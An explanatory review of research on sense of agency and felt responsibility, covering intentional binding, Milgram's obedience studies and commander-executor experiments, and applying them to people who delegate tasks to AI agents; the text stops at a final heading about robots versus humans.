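# Felt responsibility and sense of agency when AI systems act on a person's behalf

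## What are sense of agency and felt responsibility, and how are they measured?

The sense of agency is the experience of causing an event through one's own action. People normally have it when they flip a switch and see the lamp come on, but not when a doctor's hammer makes their own leg jerk. Nineteenth-century philosophers discussed this experience mostly as "the will", and psychologists have measured it in milliseconds since the early 2000s. The subject has become practical with AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as running commands or sending messages, to reach a goal a user has set. Delegation (having another person or a machine carry out an action) puts a second actor between the decision and the result, so the person who decided may feel less like the cause of the result than if they had acted themselves.

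Suppose a manager asks an AI agent to email last quarter's figures to a client. The agent finds a file, writes a covering note and sends both. The file also lists her staff's salaries, and the client passes it on. In one sense she caused the harm, whatever she feels, because no email would have gone out without her request. Her sense of agency is her feeling that she caused it, which may be weak because she never touched the file. Felt responsibility, meaning how responsible a person says they feel for an outcome, can differ from sense of agency. She might think "the agent did that" and still feel responsible because her staff trusted her with their data. Whether she is morally or legally responsible depends on such things as what she could have foreseen and whether checking the attachment was her job.

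*Sense of Agency* (Haggard, 2026), an encyclopedia article, distinguishes the facts of agency (who did what) from the experience of agency, because people sometimes feel that they did something they did not do, and sometimes do something without feeling responsible for the outcome. The article treats a guilty verdict as a judgement of agency made by other people, which may contradict the experience the defendant reports. So people who feel less responsible after delegating are not necessarily less responsible.

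Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, describe the sense of agency as a feeling of authorship over an action, and the feeling of responsibility as more explicit, more social and concerned with the action's outcome. The manager could feel full agency over typing her request and none over what the client received.

The sense of agency has two levels, a distinction that dates from 2008 and is restated in *The experience of agency* (Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss, 2013). The *feeling of agency* is an automatic registration that I am, or am not, the one doing something. It involves no beliefs or concepts. Someone typing a letter has this feeling throughout but tends to notice it only when the wrong character appears on the screen. The *judgement of agency* is a belief about who caused an event. It builds on the feeling but also draws on background knowledge,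 the setting and social norms. For example, if I am the only person in the room when I hear a noise, I can infer that I probably made it. In what follows, the judgement of agency means a person's considered statement, made afterwards, of how far they caused an event.

### Prediction and inference

The comparator model is one account of how the sense of agency arises. When a person acts, the brain sends a motor command to the muscles and a copy of it to an internal model, which predicts the movement's effects. The brain then subtracts the sensory feedback from the prediction. If nothing is left over, the person experiences the event as their own doing, whereas a mismatch makes it seem to come from outside. The comparator model descends from Hermann von Helmholtz's explanation of why the world seems to stay still when we move our eyes, which is that the brain predicts the shift of the image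 on the retina and cancels it. It explains the quick, unreflective feeling of agency much better than the judgement of agency, which draws on facts that no motor command contains. Haggard also raises a puzzle about the feeling. When an action goes to plan, the comparator's output is zero, and it is unclear how the absence of a signal could produce the positive experience of having done something. Cancellation also fits poorly with actions whose results people want to perceive, such as cooking a dish they intend to taste.

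The psychologist Daniel Wegner emphasised what happens during and after the action. In his account, people infer that they did something much as they infer the causes of other events. They conclude "I did that" most readily when they thought of the action beforehand, what happened matches the thought, and they see no other cause. In one of his experiments, a participant stood with arms hanging down while an experimenter behind reached forward through the sleeves of the participant's smock, so that the experimenter's arms appeared where the participant's would be. Participants reported a sense of control over those arms, particularly if they heard each movement announced beforehand. Their own arms had stayed still, so they had presumably issued no command whose copy a comparator could use. Synofzik and colleagues object to Wegner's account because inference comes late, goes wrong easily and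 requires concepts, whereas even crickets can tell the sensory effects of their own behaviour from outside events.

Their own proposal is that the brain uses both kinds of cue and weights each by its current reliability. Motor prediction is normally the fastest and least noisy cue, so it gets the most weight. When it is weak or missing, feedback and context count for more. If this is right, a person who delegates to an AI agent has to rely heavily on after-the-fact cues, because motor prediction covers only the person's own movements, such as typing the request. The manager's case then meets Wegner's conditions only in part. She thought of the email beforehand, but the email that went out was not quite what she had in mind, and the agent is an obvious rival cause. This application to AI agents is an extrapolation from arm movements, not a finding.

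### Intentional binding

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency would be to ask, "Did you do that?" But the question is odd, as Haggard points out, when nobody else could have done it, and it is hard to design a control condition for comparison. Researchers therefore looked for something that varies with agency and that people can report without thinking about agency, and they found it in time perception. *Temporal binding past the Libet clock* illustrates the effect with an old phone, on which an app opens a moment after the user taps its icon. People judge the tap to come later, and the app to open earlier, than they would if either event happened alone.

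Intentional binding is the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. *Voluntary action and conscious awareness* (Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras, 2002) is the classic demonstration. Nine people watched a clock hand that went round once every 2,560 milliseconds. In the baseline blocks, a single event happened and they reported where the hand had been at that moment. The event was a keypress they made whenever they liked, a tone, a hand twitch caused by a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex, or the click of the same device over a part of the brain where it caused no movement. In further blocks of 40 trials, a tone followed the keypress, twitch or click after 250 milliseconds, and participants reported where the hand had been at either the first event or the tone.

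The measure is the difference between people's average error in timing an event on its own and their error when the keypress causes the tone. People timed a lone keypress 6 milliseconds too late and a keypress that caused a tone 21 milliseconds too late, a shift of 15 milliseconds towards the tone. They timed a lone tone 15 milliseconds too late and a tone they had caused 31 milliseconds too early, a shift of 46 milliseconds towards the keypress. Subtracting both shifts from the actual gap of 250 milliseconds leaves a perceived gap of 189 milliseconds. The last column below shows the result of the same calculation for each case.

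| What came before the tone | Shift of that event | Shift of the tone | Implied gap (true gap 250 ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary keypress | 15 ms later | 46 ms earlier | 189 ms |
| Twitch from a magnetic pulse | 27 ms earlier | 31 ms later | 308 ms |
| Click only, no movement | 7 ms earlier | 8 ms earlier | 249 ms |

The experiment became famous for the contrast between the keypress and the twitch. In both cases the participant's hand moved and a tone followed after the same delay. The perceived times of the two events moved closer together when the movement was voluntary and further apart when it was involuntary. Haggard and colleagues considered whether attention could explain this, since an event that people attend to can seem to happen earlier than it did. But the best recent estimate of that bias was 12 milliseconds, too small to account for the shifts. An internal clock running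 fast or slow would not explain them either, because it would not shift judgements in opposite directions for voluntary and involuntary movements.

The sample of nine people was small, and their individual judgements varied from trial to trial by more than the shifts themselves, with standard deviations of 57 to 89 milliseconds in the blocks with a tone. The basic result has held up, though. *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (Zhao, Dang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 75 published studies and found a modest shift of the action and a large shift of the outcome. Both shifts depended on how voluntary the action was.

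A second experiment in the 2002 paper, with twelve students, varied the delay between keypress and tone. When the delay was the same throughout a block, the tone's perceived time shifted towards the keypress by 97 milliseconds at a 250-millisecond delay, 35 at 450 and 11 at 650. When the delays came in random order, it shifted towards the keypress by 32 milliseconds at the shortest delay and slightly away from it at the two longer ones. So binding is strongest when the effect comes soon and at a predictable time. The method can't be used with delays beyond about four seconds.

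Researchers have also used binding to test the prediction and inference accounts against each other. Haggard describes an experiment that he and James Moore published in 2008, in which a keypress produced a tone with high probability in some blocks and lower probability in others. When the tone was likely, the perceived time of the keypress shifted even on trials without a tone, and only a prediction could have produced that shift. When the tone was less likely, the perceived time shifted only on trials with a tone, so the tone, which came after the press, had changed when people thought they had pressed. Prediction and inference therefore both contribute, even in a task this simple.

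In nearly all such experiments, the participant's keypress is the sole cause of the tone. Few have looked at actions with several layers, such as booking a trip abroad by moving a finger a few millimetres to click on a travel website. This matters for AI agents because a request to one has several layers and also involves a second actor. Researchers also dispute whether binding reflects agency in particular or any perceived link between cause and effect.

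### The Libet clock and interval estimation

The rotating clock is older than the work on binding. Lush and Dienes (2019), in *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis*, trace the method to Wilhelm Wundt, who had people report the position of a pendulum at the moment they experienced a stimulus. Benjamin Libet later used a spot of light that circled an oscilloscope screen every 2.56 seconds, and asked people where it was when they first felt the urge to move. Psychologists still call this device the Libet clock. If a sixty-minute dial turns at that speed, each minute mark represents about 43 milliseconds, so the shift of the tone in the 2002 experiment was roughly one mark. People don't notice an error that small in themselves, but researchers can detect it by averaging over many trials.

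The clock method gives separate figures for the action and the outcome, so it shows where the binding occurs. But it takes longer, because each event needs its own block and its own baseline, and it occupies the eyes, which makes it a poor fit for tasks with much to look at. For these reasons, *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) used the other common method, interval estimation, in which people estimate how many milliseconds passed between two events. This method gives one figure for the whole gap, so it cannot show whether the perceived time of the action or of the outcome shifted.

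Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) describe a typical procedure in *Only giving orders?*. A participant pressed a key, and a tone followed after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, in random order. The researchers told participants only that the delay would be between 0 and 1,000 milliseconds. After practising, participants wrote down an estimate of the delay on every trial, using the whole scale and avoiding round numbers. The researchers dropped one person whose estimates did not rise with the true delays. The others' estimates averaged 437 milliseconds when they chose which key to press and 487 when another participant told them which one to press. The true delays averaged 500 milliseconds in both conditions.

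To see what these numbers can tell, treat them as estimates of a single tone that follows a keypress by 500 milliseconds. It is tempting to read 437 as 63 milliseconds of binding and 487 as 13. But hardly anyone knows what half a second feels like in milliseconds, and some people habitually write small numbers while others write large ones. Call that habit *b*, the amount by which a person overstates any interval of this length, and call the binding in the two conditions *B*₁ and *B*₂. Then

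437 = 500 + *b* − *B*₁

487 = 500 + *b* − *B*₂

Two equations are not enough to solve for three unknowns. If *b* is 40, binding was 103 milliseconds in one condition and 53 in the other. If *b* is −100, the same estimates mean that the events seemed farther apart than they were in both conditions, by 37 and 87 milliseconds. But subtracting one equation from the other removes *b*, so *B*₁ − *B*₂ = 50 whatever the person's habit with numbers. This 50-millisecond difference means that binding was stronger in the condition with the shorter estimates, which researchers take as a sign of a stronger feeling of agency there.

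The subtraction works only if the habit is the same in both conditions, so experimenters prefer to test the same people in each. In their 2022 experiment, Caspar and colleagues also standardised the estimates by subtracting each person's average and dividing by that person's spread, so that someone who uses the whole scale does not outweigh someone who stays near the middle.

A comparison can rank two conditions, but it can't show how strong the feeling of agency is in either. If two conditions produce equal estimates, the feeling may be strong in both or weak in both. To tell which, researchers need a third condition in which people plainly act for themselves.

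### Ratings of control, causation and responsibility

Researchers measure the judgement of agency and felt responsibility by asking people questions. Some ask how much control people felt they had, some how far they caused the outcome, and some how responsible they felt. The answers are often grouped together as "agency", but they can differ. Someone who rolls a six causes it but has no control over it, and a dog owner may feel responsible for a bite that they neither caused nor could have controlled. The manager with the leaked salaries could say without contradiction that she partly caused the leak, had no control over which file went out, and feels entirely responsible. If a questionnaire averaged her three answers, the score would not accurately reflect any of them.

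Didion and colleagues had participants press a key to make a computer move a game character, then rate how far they felt they had caused the movement, from 0 ("I did not cause the movement") to 4 ("It was me who caused the movement"). The paper treats these answers as ratings of control, although the scale's wording is about causation. Participants may also have interpreted the question as being about control. When the computer picked the direction at random, they mostly gave low ratings, even though the character would not have moved without their keypress, so they apparently took "caused" to mean something closer to "decided".

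Studies differ in what they ask people to rate their responsibility for. In the 2018 experiment, Caspar and colleagues asked people after the session to rate, as a percentage, how responsible they had felt in each role they had played. Participants in the 2022 experiments rated their responsibility for the outcomes of the orders they had given, using a line from "not responsible at all" to "fully responsible". These two ratings need not agree, because a person could feel responsible for playing their part properly but much less responsible for the outcome.

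A weakness of all such ratings is that participants can tell what they measure. Lush and Dienes warn that explicit reports of agency may shift towards what participants think the experimenter expects. People may also adjust their responsibility ratings to look better, since few like to admit that they felt nothing after hurting somebody. Ratings are also less immediate than time estimates. Participants estimate an interval within seconds of each tone, but they usually rate their responsibility only once per condition, after dozens of trials, and so report a remembered overall impression. Time estimates are popular because they avoid most of these problems, but they cannot replace asking people directly, because they don't show whether the manager thinks she is responsible for the leak.

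## What happens to felt responsibility when people act on orders?

A person who obeys an order carries out an action that someone else chose, which is the reverse of choosing an action and having an AI agent carry it out. Findings about obedience therefore apply to delegation only by analogy, but they help show how much of felt responsibility comes from choosing an action and how much from performing it.

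### Milgram and the agentic state

In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale University that they were helping with a study of punishment and learning. Each volunteer read word pairs to a "learner" in the next room and was told to punish each mistake with a stronger electric shock, in 30 steps from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an accomplice and received no shocks. If the volunteer hesitated, the experimenter used up to four prompts, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) reported that 26 of 40 participants continued to 450 volts.

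Milgram later explained this by an "agentic state", in which people see themselves as instruments for carrying out someone else's wishes. According to Blass's summary in *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years* (1999), a person in this state feels responsible to the authority but not for what the authority tells them to do. Someone who says they were only following orders may therefore be honestly describing how they felt.

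Milgram ran 23 variations of the experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) compiles the results with the help of his original notes. The table shows how obedience varied with the participant's distance from the shock and from the experimenter.

| Variation | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Participant gives the shocks and hears the learner protest from the next room | 25 of 40 |
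| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Participant holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Participant reads the word pairs while someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves, with only a telephone link | 9 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |

The fourth row is the closest to delegation. The participant kept the session going while an accomplice posing as another volunteer worked the switches, and all but three participants stayed to the end. They may have stayed partly because they were watching a peer obey. In a different variation, two accomplices urged the participant to obey but left the switches to him, and 29 of 40 went to 450 volts, so peer example probably does not explain the whole increase. Haslam and colleagues found that an indirect role raised obedience even after they adjusted for the other features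 that Milgram varied. But only one variation gave participants an indirect role, so this finding depends on the same 40 people.

In an Australian experiment by Kilham and Mann (1974), an accomplice passed the experimenter's orders to participants, who took the accomplice for another volunteer. According to Blass, 28% of the participants given these orders obeyed fully (40% of the men and 16% of the women), the lowest rate he found for any standard version of Milgram's experiment. People may be less likely to obey an order when a peer passes it on, but 11 of 20 participants in one of Milgram's variations obeyed a peer whom the experimenter had left in charge. The low rate could also reflect the country or the period, since the experiment took place outside the United States about a decade after Milgram's.

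Obedience rates don't measure felt responsibility, because a person can obey while feeling entirely responsible. *The Obedience Experiments*, a book chapter that reviews Milgram's work, describes how he asked participants in four variations of his experiment to divide responsibility for the shocks between themselves, the experimenter and the learner. Those who had defied the experimenter held themselves mainly responsible. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports that those who had obeyed to the end gave the experimenter only slightly more responsibility than they gave themselves. If the agentic state removed felt responsibility for the shocks, the experimenter's share should have been much larger.

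Grzyb and Dolinski defend the agentic state by pointing out that participants answered questions about their responsibility afterwards, when they had time to reflect and blame themselves. They may have felt differently while pressing the switches. This reply is reasonable, but Milgram's explanation still lacks direct support because he didn't measure felt responsibility as participants acted.

Obedience can also be explained without a loss of felt responsibility. *Working Toward the Experimenter* (Reicher, Haslam and Smith, 2012) proposes that participants identified with the experimenter and willingly pursued what they took to be his goals. Critics of the agentic state add that the first three prompts, which were closer to requests, usually worked, while the fourth, the only outright order, led to refusal. Grzyb and Dolinski answer that a polite request from an authority can amount to a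 command, and that the fourth prompt contradicted an earlier promise that participants could leave. They also report a simpler explanation, that people dread confrontation. Full obedience averaged 55% in the variations where stopping meant openly defying the experimenter and 11% in those where it did not. Someone who continues out of embarrassment may still feel very responsible for what they are doing.

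Grzyb and Dolinski's experiment, a shortened version of Milgram's that ended at 150 volts, tested the role of responsibility indirectly, without asking participants how responsible they felt. Half of the 80 participants first spent about eight minutes teaching the learner eight pairs of syllables, which should have made them feel partly responsible for his mistakes. The other half only examined him. Nine of the teachers and four of the others refused to finish. That difference could easily be chance, but the teachers did need more prompting.

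### Free choice compared with orders

Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016), in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, used real harm instead of Milgram's fake shocks, and measured agency while people were obeying. Women students who did not know each other sat face to face in pairs. One pressed keys and the other was the "victim", and they swapped roles halfway through. In one group (data from 39 women), pressing the harmful key took 5 pence from the victim and gave it to the presser. In the other (19 women), the harmful key gave the victim a painful electric shock on the hand and earned the presser 5 pence. A second key did no harm and earned nothing. Both keys produced a tone after a short delay, and the presser estimated the length of the delay.

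In the free-choice condition, the participant decided on each of 60 trials whether to harm the victim, while the experimenter looked away. In the coerced condition, the experimenter stood next to her and told her which key to press. Two control conditions had no victim. In the active one, she pressed a key whenever she liked, and in the passive one, the experimenter pressed her finger down on the key.

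The estimates averaged 370 milliseconds after free choices and 437 after orders, so binding was 67 milliseconds weaker under orders. Estimates under orders did not differ significantly from those in the passive control condition. Caspar and colleagues concluded that people who obey may experience their actions as something closer to passive movements. That may be too strong, because the lack of a significant difference does not show that the two experiences were alike. Free choice also always came before coercion, so that participants would not imitate the experimenter's pattern when choosing for themselves. Any drift in their estimates over the session could therefore have added to the effect.

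The researchers found no sign that the effect depended on whether the harm was a shock or a loss of money, or on whether the woman did any harm on that trial. Even an order to spare the victim weakened binding, so the effect is unlikely to be a way of disowning a particular harmful act. It may not require coercion either. Caspar and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the sense of agency weakens as people have fewer actions to choose from, and a person under orders has, in effect, only one. To separate the effect of coercion from that of having no choice, an experiment would need a condition in which someone without authority picks the key.

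A second experiment, with usable data from 20 women, included only the shocks and added electrodes on the scalp. Binding was again weaker under orders, with average estimates of 424.5 milliseconds against 366. This time participants also rated how responsible they had felt in each condition:

| Condition | Average felt responsibility |
|---|---|
| Free choice whether to shock | 87% |
| Active control (own keypress, no victim) | 56% |
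| Orders | 35% |
| Passive control (finger pushed down, no victim) | 18% |

Orders cut felt responsibility by more than half but did not eliminate it, so the ratings fit a weaker claim than Milgram's. Participants also felt clearly more responsible when they acted on orders than when their finger was pushed, a difference that did not appear in their time estimates.

The electrodes recorded the N1, a negative voltage that the brain produces about a tenth of a second after a sound. It averaged 10.7 microvolts after free choices and about 8 after orders, although the tones were identical. Even the passive condition produced a larger average, 10, than orders did. Caspar and colleagues interpret this as a kind of distancing, in which the brain processes the outcomes of coerced actions less fully. But the N1 also grows when people attend to a sound, so participants may have listened less closely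 when someone else had made the decision.

### Does the effect hold up?

In the 2018 experiment by Caspar and colleagues, executors again showed weaker binding under orders, by 50 milliseconds. *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* (Caspar, Beyer and colleagues, 2021) analysed 25 people who gave shocks from inside a brain scanner and 25 who did so outside it. In the scanner, binding averaged 73 milliseconds after free choices and 74 after orders, so orders did not weaken it. Outside the scanner, it averaged 192 milliseconds after free choices and 176 after orders. That 16-millisecond difference is about a quarter of the one in the first 2016 experiment, and it was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in the predicted direction alone.

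Orders greatly reduced the responsibility people reported, even where they had no effect on average binding. Reported responsibility fell from 855 to 316 on the study's scale in the scanner, and from 915 to 349 outside it. The effect on binding may have been missing because the experimenter was in another room and the orders came over an audio link. Caspar and colleagues compare this with Milgram's telephone variation, in which obedience dropped. But participants in the scanner also could not see their hands and used unfamiliar buttons, and their binding was weak even when they chose freely.

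Participants varied widely around the average. Some people's binding weakened under orders and others' did not, and those with a larger drop in binding tended to report a larger drop in responsibility (a correlation of 0.38). The medial frontal gyrus, an area near the midline of the brain that earlier studies had linked to voluntary choice and to conflict between plans, was relatively more active in participants whose binding held up under orders, and in those whose responsibility ratings held up. Caspar and colleagues suggest that these people were still trying to act on their own decisions and had to overcome a conflict with the order. This is plausible, but it infers a mental process from activity in one brain area in 25 people. The study also does not show that people who keep their sense of agency are more likely to disobey, since hardly anyone disobeyed.

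Caspar, Rovai and colleagues (2025) did find weaker binding under orders in a scanner. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no difference between civilians and military officer cadets in brain activity related to binding. They took this to suggest that people's everyday surroundings matter little. With only 19 cadets and 24 civilians, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The cadets were also unusual among soldiers. Co-author Axel Cleeremans notes in a press release from the study's funder (BIAL Foundation, *Do we feel less moral responsibility when following orders?*, 2025) that trainee officers learn to take responsibility for their actions, and that an earlier study had found a reduced sense of agency in people of low military rank.

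Emilie Caspar and Cleeremans co-wrote all four studies, so these are not independent replications. In them, the drop in felt responsibility is large and consistent, while the change in binding ranges from 67 milliseconds to none.

### From orders to AI systems

The analogy with obedience is closest when a person carries out what an AI system recommends. Suppose the manager's AI agent had told her which file to attach, and she had attached it and pressed "send" herself. Like the women in the coerced condition, she would have performed an action she had not selected. If that is enough to weaken the sense of agency, she should feel less like the author of the email than if she had picked the file. If the effect requires pressure from an authority, a recommendation she is free to ignore should weaken her sense of agency much less. She would also have asked for the advice and been able to check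 it, whereas the participants could not influence which order came next.

Two obedience experiments used recorded orders, which resemble orders from a machine. Fifteen of Milgram's 40 participants went to 450 volts when the experimenter had left recorded instructions, fewer than when he stayed in the room. The 2021 scanner study also used recordings, with small variations and background noise to make them sound live, and responsibility ratings still fell steeply. In both cases, the orders came from a human experimenter. The results suggest that a person need not be present to lower someone's felt responsibility, but they don't show how people respond when they know a machine made the decision.

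In the 2016 experiment, responsibility ratings averaged 87% when people both chose and acted, 35% when they acted without choosing, and 18% when they did neither, though in that last condition there was no victim to feel responsible for. Choosing clearly adds a great deal to felt responsibility when people also perform the action. The experiment did not include people who choose without acting, which is the position of a person who gives an order to someone else or a task to an AI agent.

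## Do people who give the orders feel responsible for the result?

People who act on orders say they feel much less responsible for what they do. In 2018, Caspar and colleagues asked whether the person who gave the order feels that responsibility instead. Their "socially optimistic" hypothesis is that the commander does, and armies rely on something like it when they hold officers responsible for what their soldiers do. Their "socially pessimistic" hypothesis is that neither person feels responsible, because the commander doesn't carry out the action and the executor didn't choose it.

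If commanders don't feel responsible, delegating a task to an AI agent could mean that no human does. However, the experiments on giving orders used people, a device that pressed buttons or a simple computer program to carry out the orders, not present-day AI agents.

### Leaders and followers

*Action and perception in social contexts* (Pfister, Obhi and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people show intentional binding for something they cause another person to do. Two participants sat side by side with one key each. The leader pressed whenever they liked, and a tone followed after 100 to 600 milliseconds. The follower had to press the other key as quickly as possible after hearing the tone. The pair learned which of them had to estimate the interval only at the end of each trial, so both had to pay attention throughout.

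Each of the 28 participants played both roles. Leaders gave shorter estimates than followers for the gap between the leader's keypress and the tone, which is ordinary binding. They also gave shorter estimates for the gap between the tone and the follower's keypress. This suggests that leaders felt some agency over another person's movement.

In a second experiment, with usable data from 23 people, the follower's keypress also produced a tone. Leaders again showed binding for the follower's keypress, but leaders and followers did not differ significantly in their estimates of the time between that keypress and the final tone. Leaders seem to have felt that they caused the follower's keypress, but not the tone it produced.

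Pfister and colleagues conclude that neither person showed binding for the final tone. But their method only compares the two people's estimates with each other, so both may have felt some agency over the tone. If the leaders did feel none, it may be because they knew the follower had caused the tone, because it came late, or because two other events had happened since their own keypress. The binding for the follower's keypress may also have another explanation, since leaders chose when to start while followers had to react.

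Didion and colleagues later repeated this design with a computer as the follower. Caspar and colleagues were concerned instead that the leaders had hardly any power, since they could only press one key and nothing of consequence followed.

### Spoken orders

In the first of the 2018 experiments, 36 women took part in groups of three and took turns as commander, executor and victim. Each started with €20. For 60 trials, the executor decided whether to give the victim a painful electric shock while the commander sat and watched. For another 60, the commander stood next to the executor and told her each time whether to give a shock. The executor earned €0.05 for each shock, and so did the commander if she had ordered it. The commander and executor separately estimated the delay between the executor's keypress and a tone.

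| Role | Who decided | Average estimate | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | Executor | 437 ms | 89% |
| Executor | Commander | 487 ms | 41% |
| Commander | Executor | 475 ms | not reported |
| Commander | Commander | 477 ms | 81.5% |

The commanders' average estimates were almost identical when they gave the orders and when they watched. If the feeling of agency had passed to them, their estimates should have been clearly shorter when they gave the orders. Caspar and colleagues calculated that the data were about four times as likely if commanding had no effect as if it had an effect like the one free choice had on executors in their 2016 study. The same women's estimates were 40 milliseconds shorter when they chose and pressed the key themselves than when they chose and someone else pressed it. Choosing therefore strengthened binding only in people who also carried out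 their choice.

Commanders rated their responsibility at 81.5%, which was not significantly below the 89% they reported when they chose and acted themselves. They said they felt highly responsible even though their time estimates were no different from those of a bystander.

Caspar and colleagues suggest that commanders say they feel responsible because they know they should. That is possible, but the ratings may also be sincere. The commanders were estimating a delay that began with someone else's keypress, and a commander can feel entirely responsible for the pain without experiencing the executor's finger movement as her own.

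The gap between commanding and acting also varied from person to person. Women who scored higher on a questionnaire about psychopathic traits showed weaker binding when giving orders, relative to when they acted freely. In the paper's results, this pattern was linked to impulsivity and poor self-control but not to callousness, although its discussion section links the pattern to callousness. The analysis was exploratory and involved fewer than 36 people, so it needs repeating before anyone draws conclusions about who should be in charge.

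### Orders by keyboard

In the first experiment, commanders gave their orders aloud, while executors pressed a key. The feeling of agency depends heavily on motor signals, so the commanders' binding may have been weak only because they hadn't pressed a key. In a second experiment, with usable data from 31 women, commanders therefore gave their orders by pressing a key marked "shock" or "no shock". The order appeared on the executor's screen, and the executor then pressed her own key, which produced the tone and any shock. Commanders wore headphones so that they could hear the tone but not the executor's keypress. They estimated the delay from their own keypress to the tone.

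The experiment had three conditions. In one, the executor had to obey the commander's order. In another, she had to obey the order on her screen, but the computer had picked it at random, so it matched the commander's choice only about half the time. In the third, the executor saw the commander's order on her screen but could ignore it. All the women knew which condition they were in.

After the researchers allowed for the actual delays, commanders' estimates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. This is good evidence against the idea that commanders lacked binding only because they spoke instead of pressing a key. If that were the reason, a keypress that reliably decided the outcome should have produced more binding than one that another person could overrule.

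The result is weaker evidence that commanders had little feeling of agency at all. It comes from comparing different ways of commanding, and commanders' estimates could not be compared with executors' because the two were timing different intervals. The commanders' intervals were also longer and less regular because they included the executor's response time. Caspar and colleagues reply that other studies have found binding at delays of up to four seconds. They also note that every woman knew she would play all three roles, which may have made each role feel less like her own.

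The keyboard experiment produced clearer results for felt responsibility:

| What the executor had to do | Executor's felt responsibility | Commander's felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the commander's order | 37% | 90% |
| Obey a randomly picked order | 36% | 64% |
| Decide whether to follow the commander's order | 83% | 42% |

Executors rated their responsibility 46 points lower when they had to obey the commander than when they could decide, and commanders rated theirs 48 points higher. That looks very much like responsibility passing from executor to commander, as the optimistic hypothesis predicts. When the computer picked the orders, commanders felt 26 points less responsible than when executors obeyed them, but executors did not feel more responsible.

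The questionnaire did not require the two columns to balance, but the same women filled in both after the session. They may have been applying a general belief that whoever decides is responsible, rather than reporting what they had felt at the time. Even so, the ratings fit the optimistic hypothesis well. Caspar and colleagues describe their results as pessimistic because they give more weight to the time estimates. A fairer reading is that felt responsibility passes to commanders but the feeling of agency apparently does not.

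These conditions resemble different ways an AI agent might behave. If an agent does exactly what its user asked, the user is like a commander whose executor has to obey. If it often does something else, the user is more like a commander whose orders the computer replaced at random, and may feel less responsible without anyone else feeling more so. Most requests to AI agents fall in between, because the user sets the goal and the agent decides how to reach it, whereas the commanders in these experiments chose between two fully specified outcomes. For example, the manager whose agent sent the wrong file decided that an email should go out, but not what was in it.

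The two experiments also differed in whether people did more harm as commanders or as free executors. With spoken orders, women chose slightly more shocks as commanders (31.6 out of 60) than as free executors (29.2). With keyboards, they chose more as free executors (36.3) than as commanders (31.3). Caspar and colleagues think this is because the victim could hear who was deciding in the first experiment but could not tell in the second, so executors could avoid blame because the victim might assume they were following an order. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the result and have not tested it.

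### Human and robot executors

In 2022, Caspar and colleagues compared people who commanded a human with people who commanded a robot. They also included intermediaries, who passed on someone else's order. The 48 participants came in pairs, and each gave orders for part of the session and was the victim for the rest. The person giving orders sat in a separate room, watched the victim's hand on live video, and pressed "shock" or "no shock" to tell the human or robot which button to press.

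The human executor was a member of the research team, and the robot was a mechanical device that did not look human. Commanders decided for themselves on each of 60 trials with each executor. Intermediaries heard the experimenter's order on each of 60 trials and passed it on to the human. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, people did almost the same task in a brain scanner. The table shows how responsible people in both experiments felt for the outcomes of their orders.

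| Role | Main experiment | Scanner experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Commander of a robot | 86.2% | 82% |
| Commander of a human | 75.6% | 81% |
| Intermediary | 55.8% | 56.2% |

Commanders felt 20 to 30 points more responsible than intermediaries, so making a decision increases felt responsibility even when someone or something else carries it out. Intermediaries, who passed on the orders, still rated their responsibility at over 55%, perhaps because they could refuse, as 13 of the 48 did on some trials.

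Only the main experiment measured binding, which did not differ between the three roles. In the same experiment, scalp electrodes recorded the P3, a positive voltage that appeared about four tenths of a second after the shock. The P3 was larger when the victim received a shock than when the victim did not, by an average of 8.5 microvolts when people commanded the robot, 5.1 when they commanded the human, and 5.4 when they were intermediaries. Caspar and colleagues take this to mean that people responded more strongly to the victim's pain when a robot carried out their orders.

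A follow-up experiment tested whether the P3 was just a response to seeing the victim's hand twitch. Harmless shocks now made the hand twitch too, but painful shocks still produced a larger P3. The P3 difference between painful and harmless shocks was about twice as large when people gave a robot their own orders as when they passed on the experimenter's. That supports the link between deciding and responding to the victim's pain. The follow-up had no human executor, so it did not repeat the comparison between human and robot executors. In the main experiment, two brain voltages that follow the P3 and also respond to other people's pain did not differ clearly between the human and the robot.

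Caspar and colleagues attribute the robot's effect to its apparent lack of will, which leaves the commander with nobody to share responsibility with. The human executor also obeyed every order, but people see a human as acting intentionally, so the commander can feel that the two share responsibility. If this explanation is right, replacing a human subordinate with a machine could make the person in charge feel more responsible.

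The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. People who commanded the robot felt more responsible than people who commanded the human in the main experiment, but not clearly so in the scanner experiment, where the difference was only one point. In both experiments, people ordered nearly the same number of shocks from the robot as from the human. The main experiment may also have exaggerated the difference in responsibility, because participants knew the human executor belonged to the research team and may have found it easier to share responsibility with a researcher than with an ordinary subordinate.

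The binding result comes from only 28 of the 48 participants. The researchers excluded some because their estimates did not rise with the actual delays, and others because they ordered fewer than 5 or more than 55 shocks out of 60 in at least one condition. The analysis therefore left out people who almost always refused or almost always agreed to hurt the victim. No one in the experiment gave shocks directly, so the study has no baseline for judging whether the feeling of agency was weak or strong in all three roles.

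People who felt more responsible as commanders ordered fewer shocks (a correlation of −0.39). Feeling responsible may have led them to order fewer, but people who had ordered many shocks may also have played down their responsibility afterwards.

### Is an AI agent more like the robot or the human?

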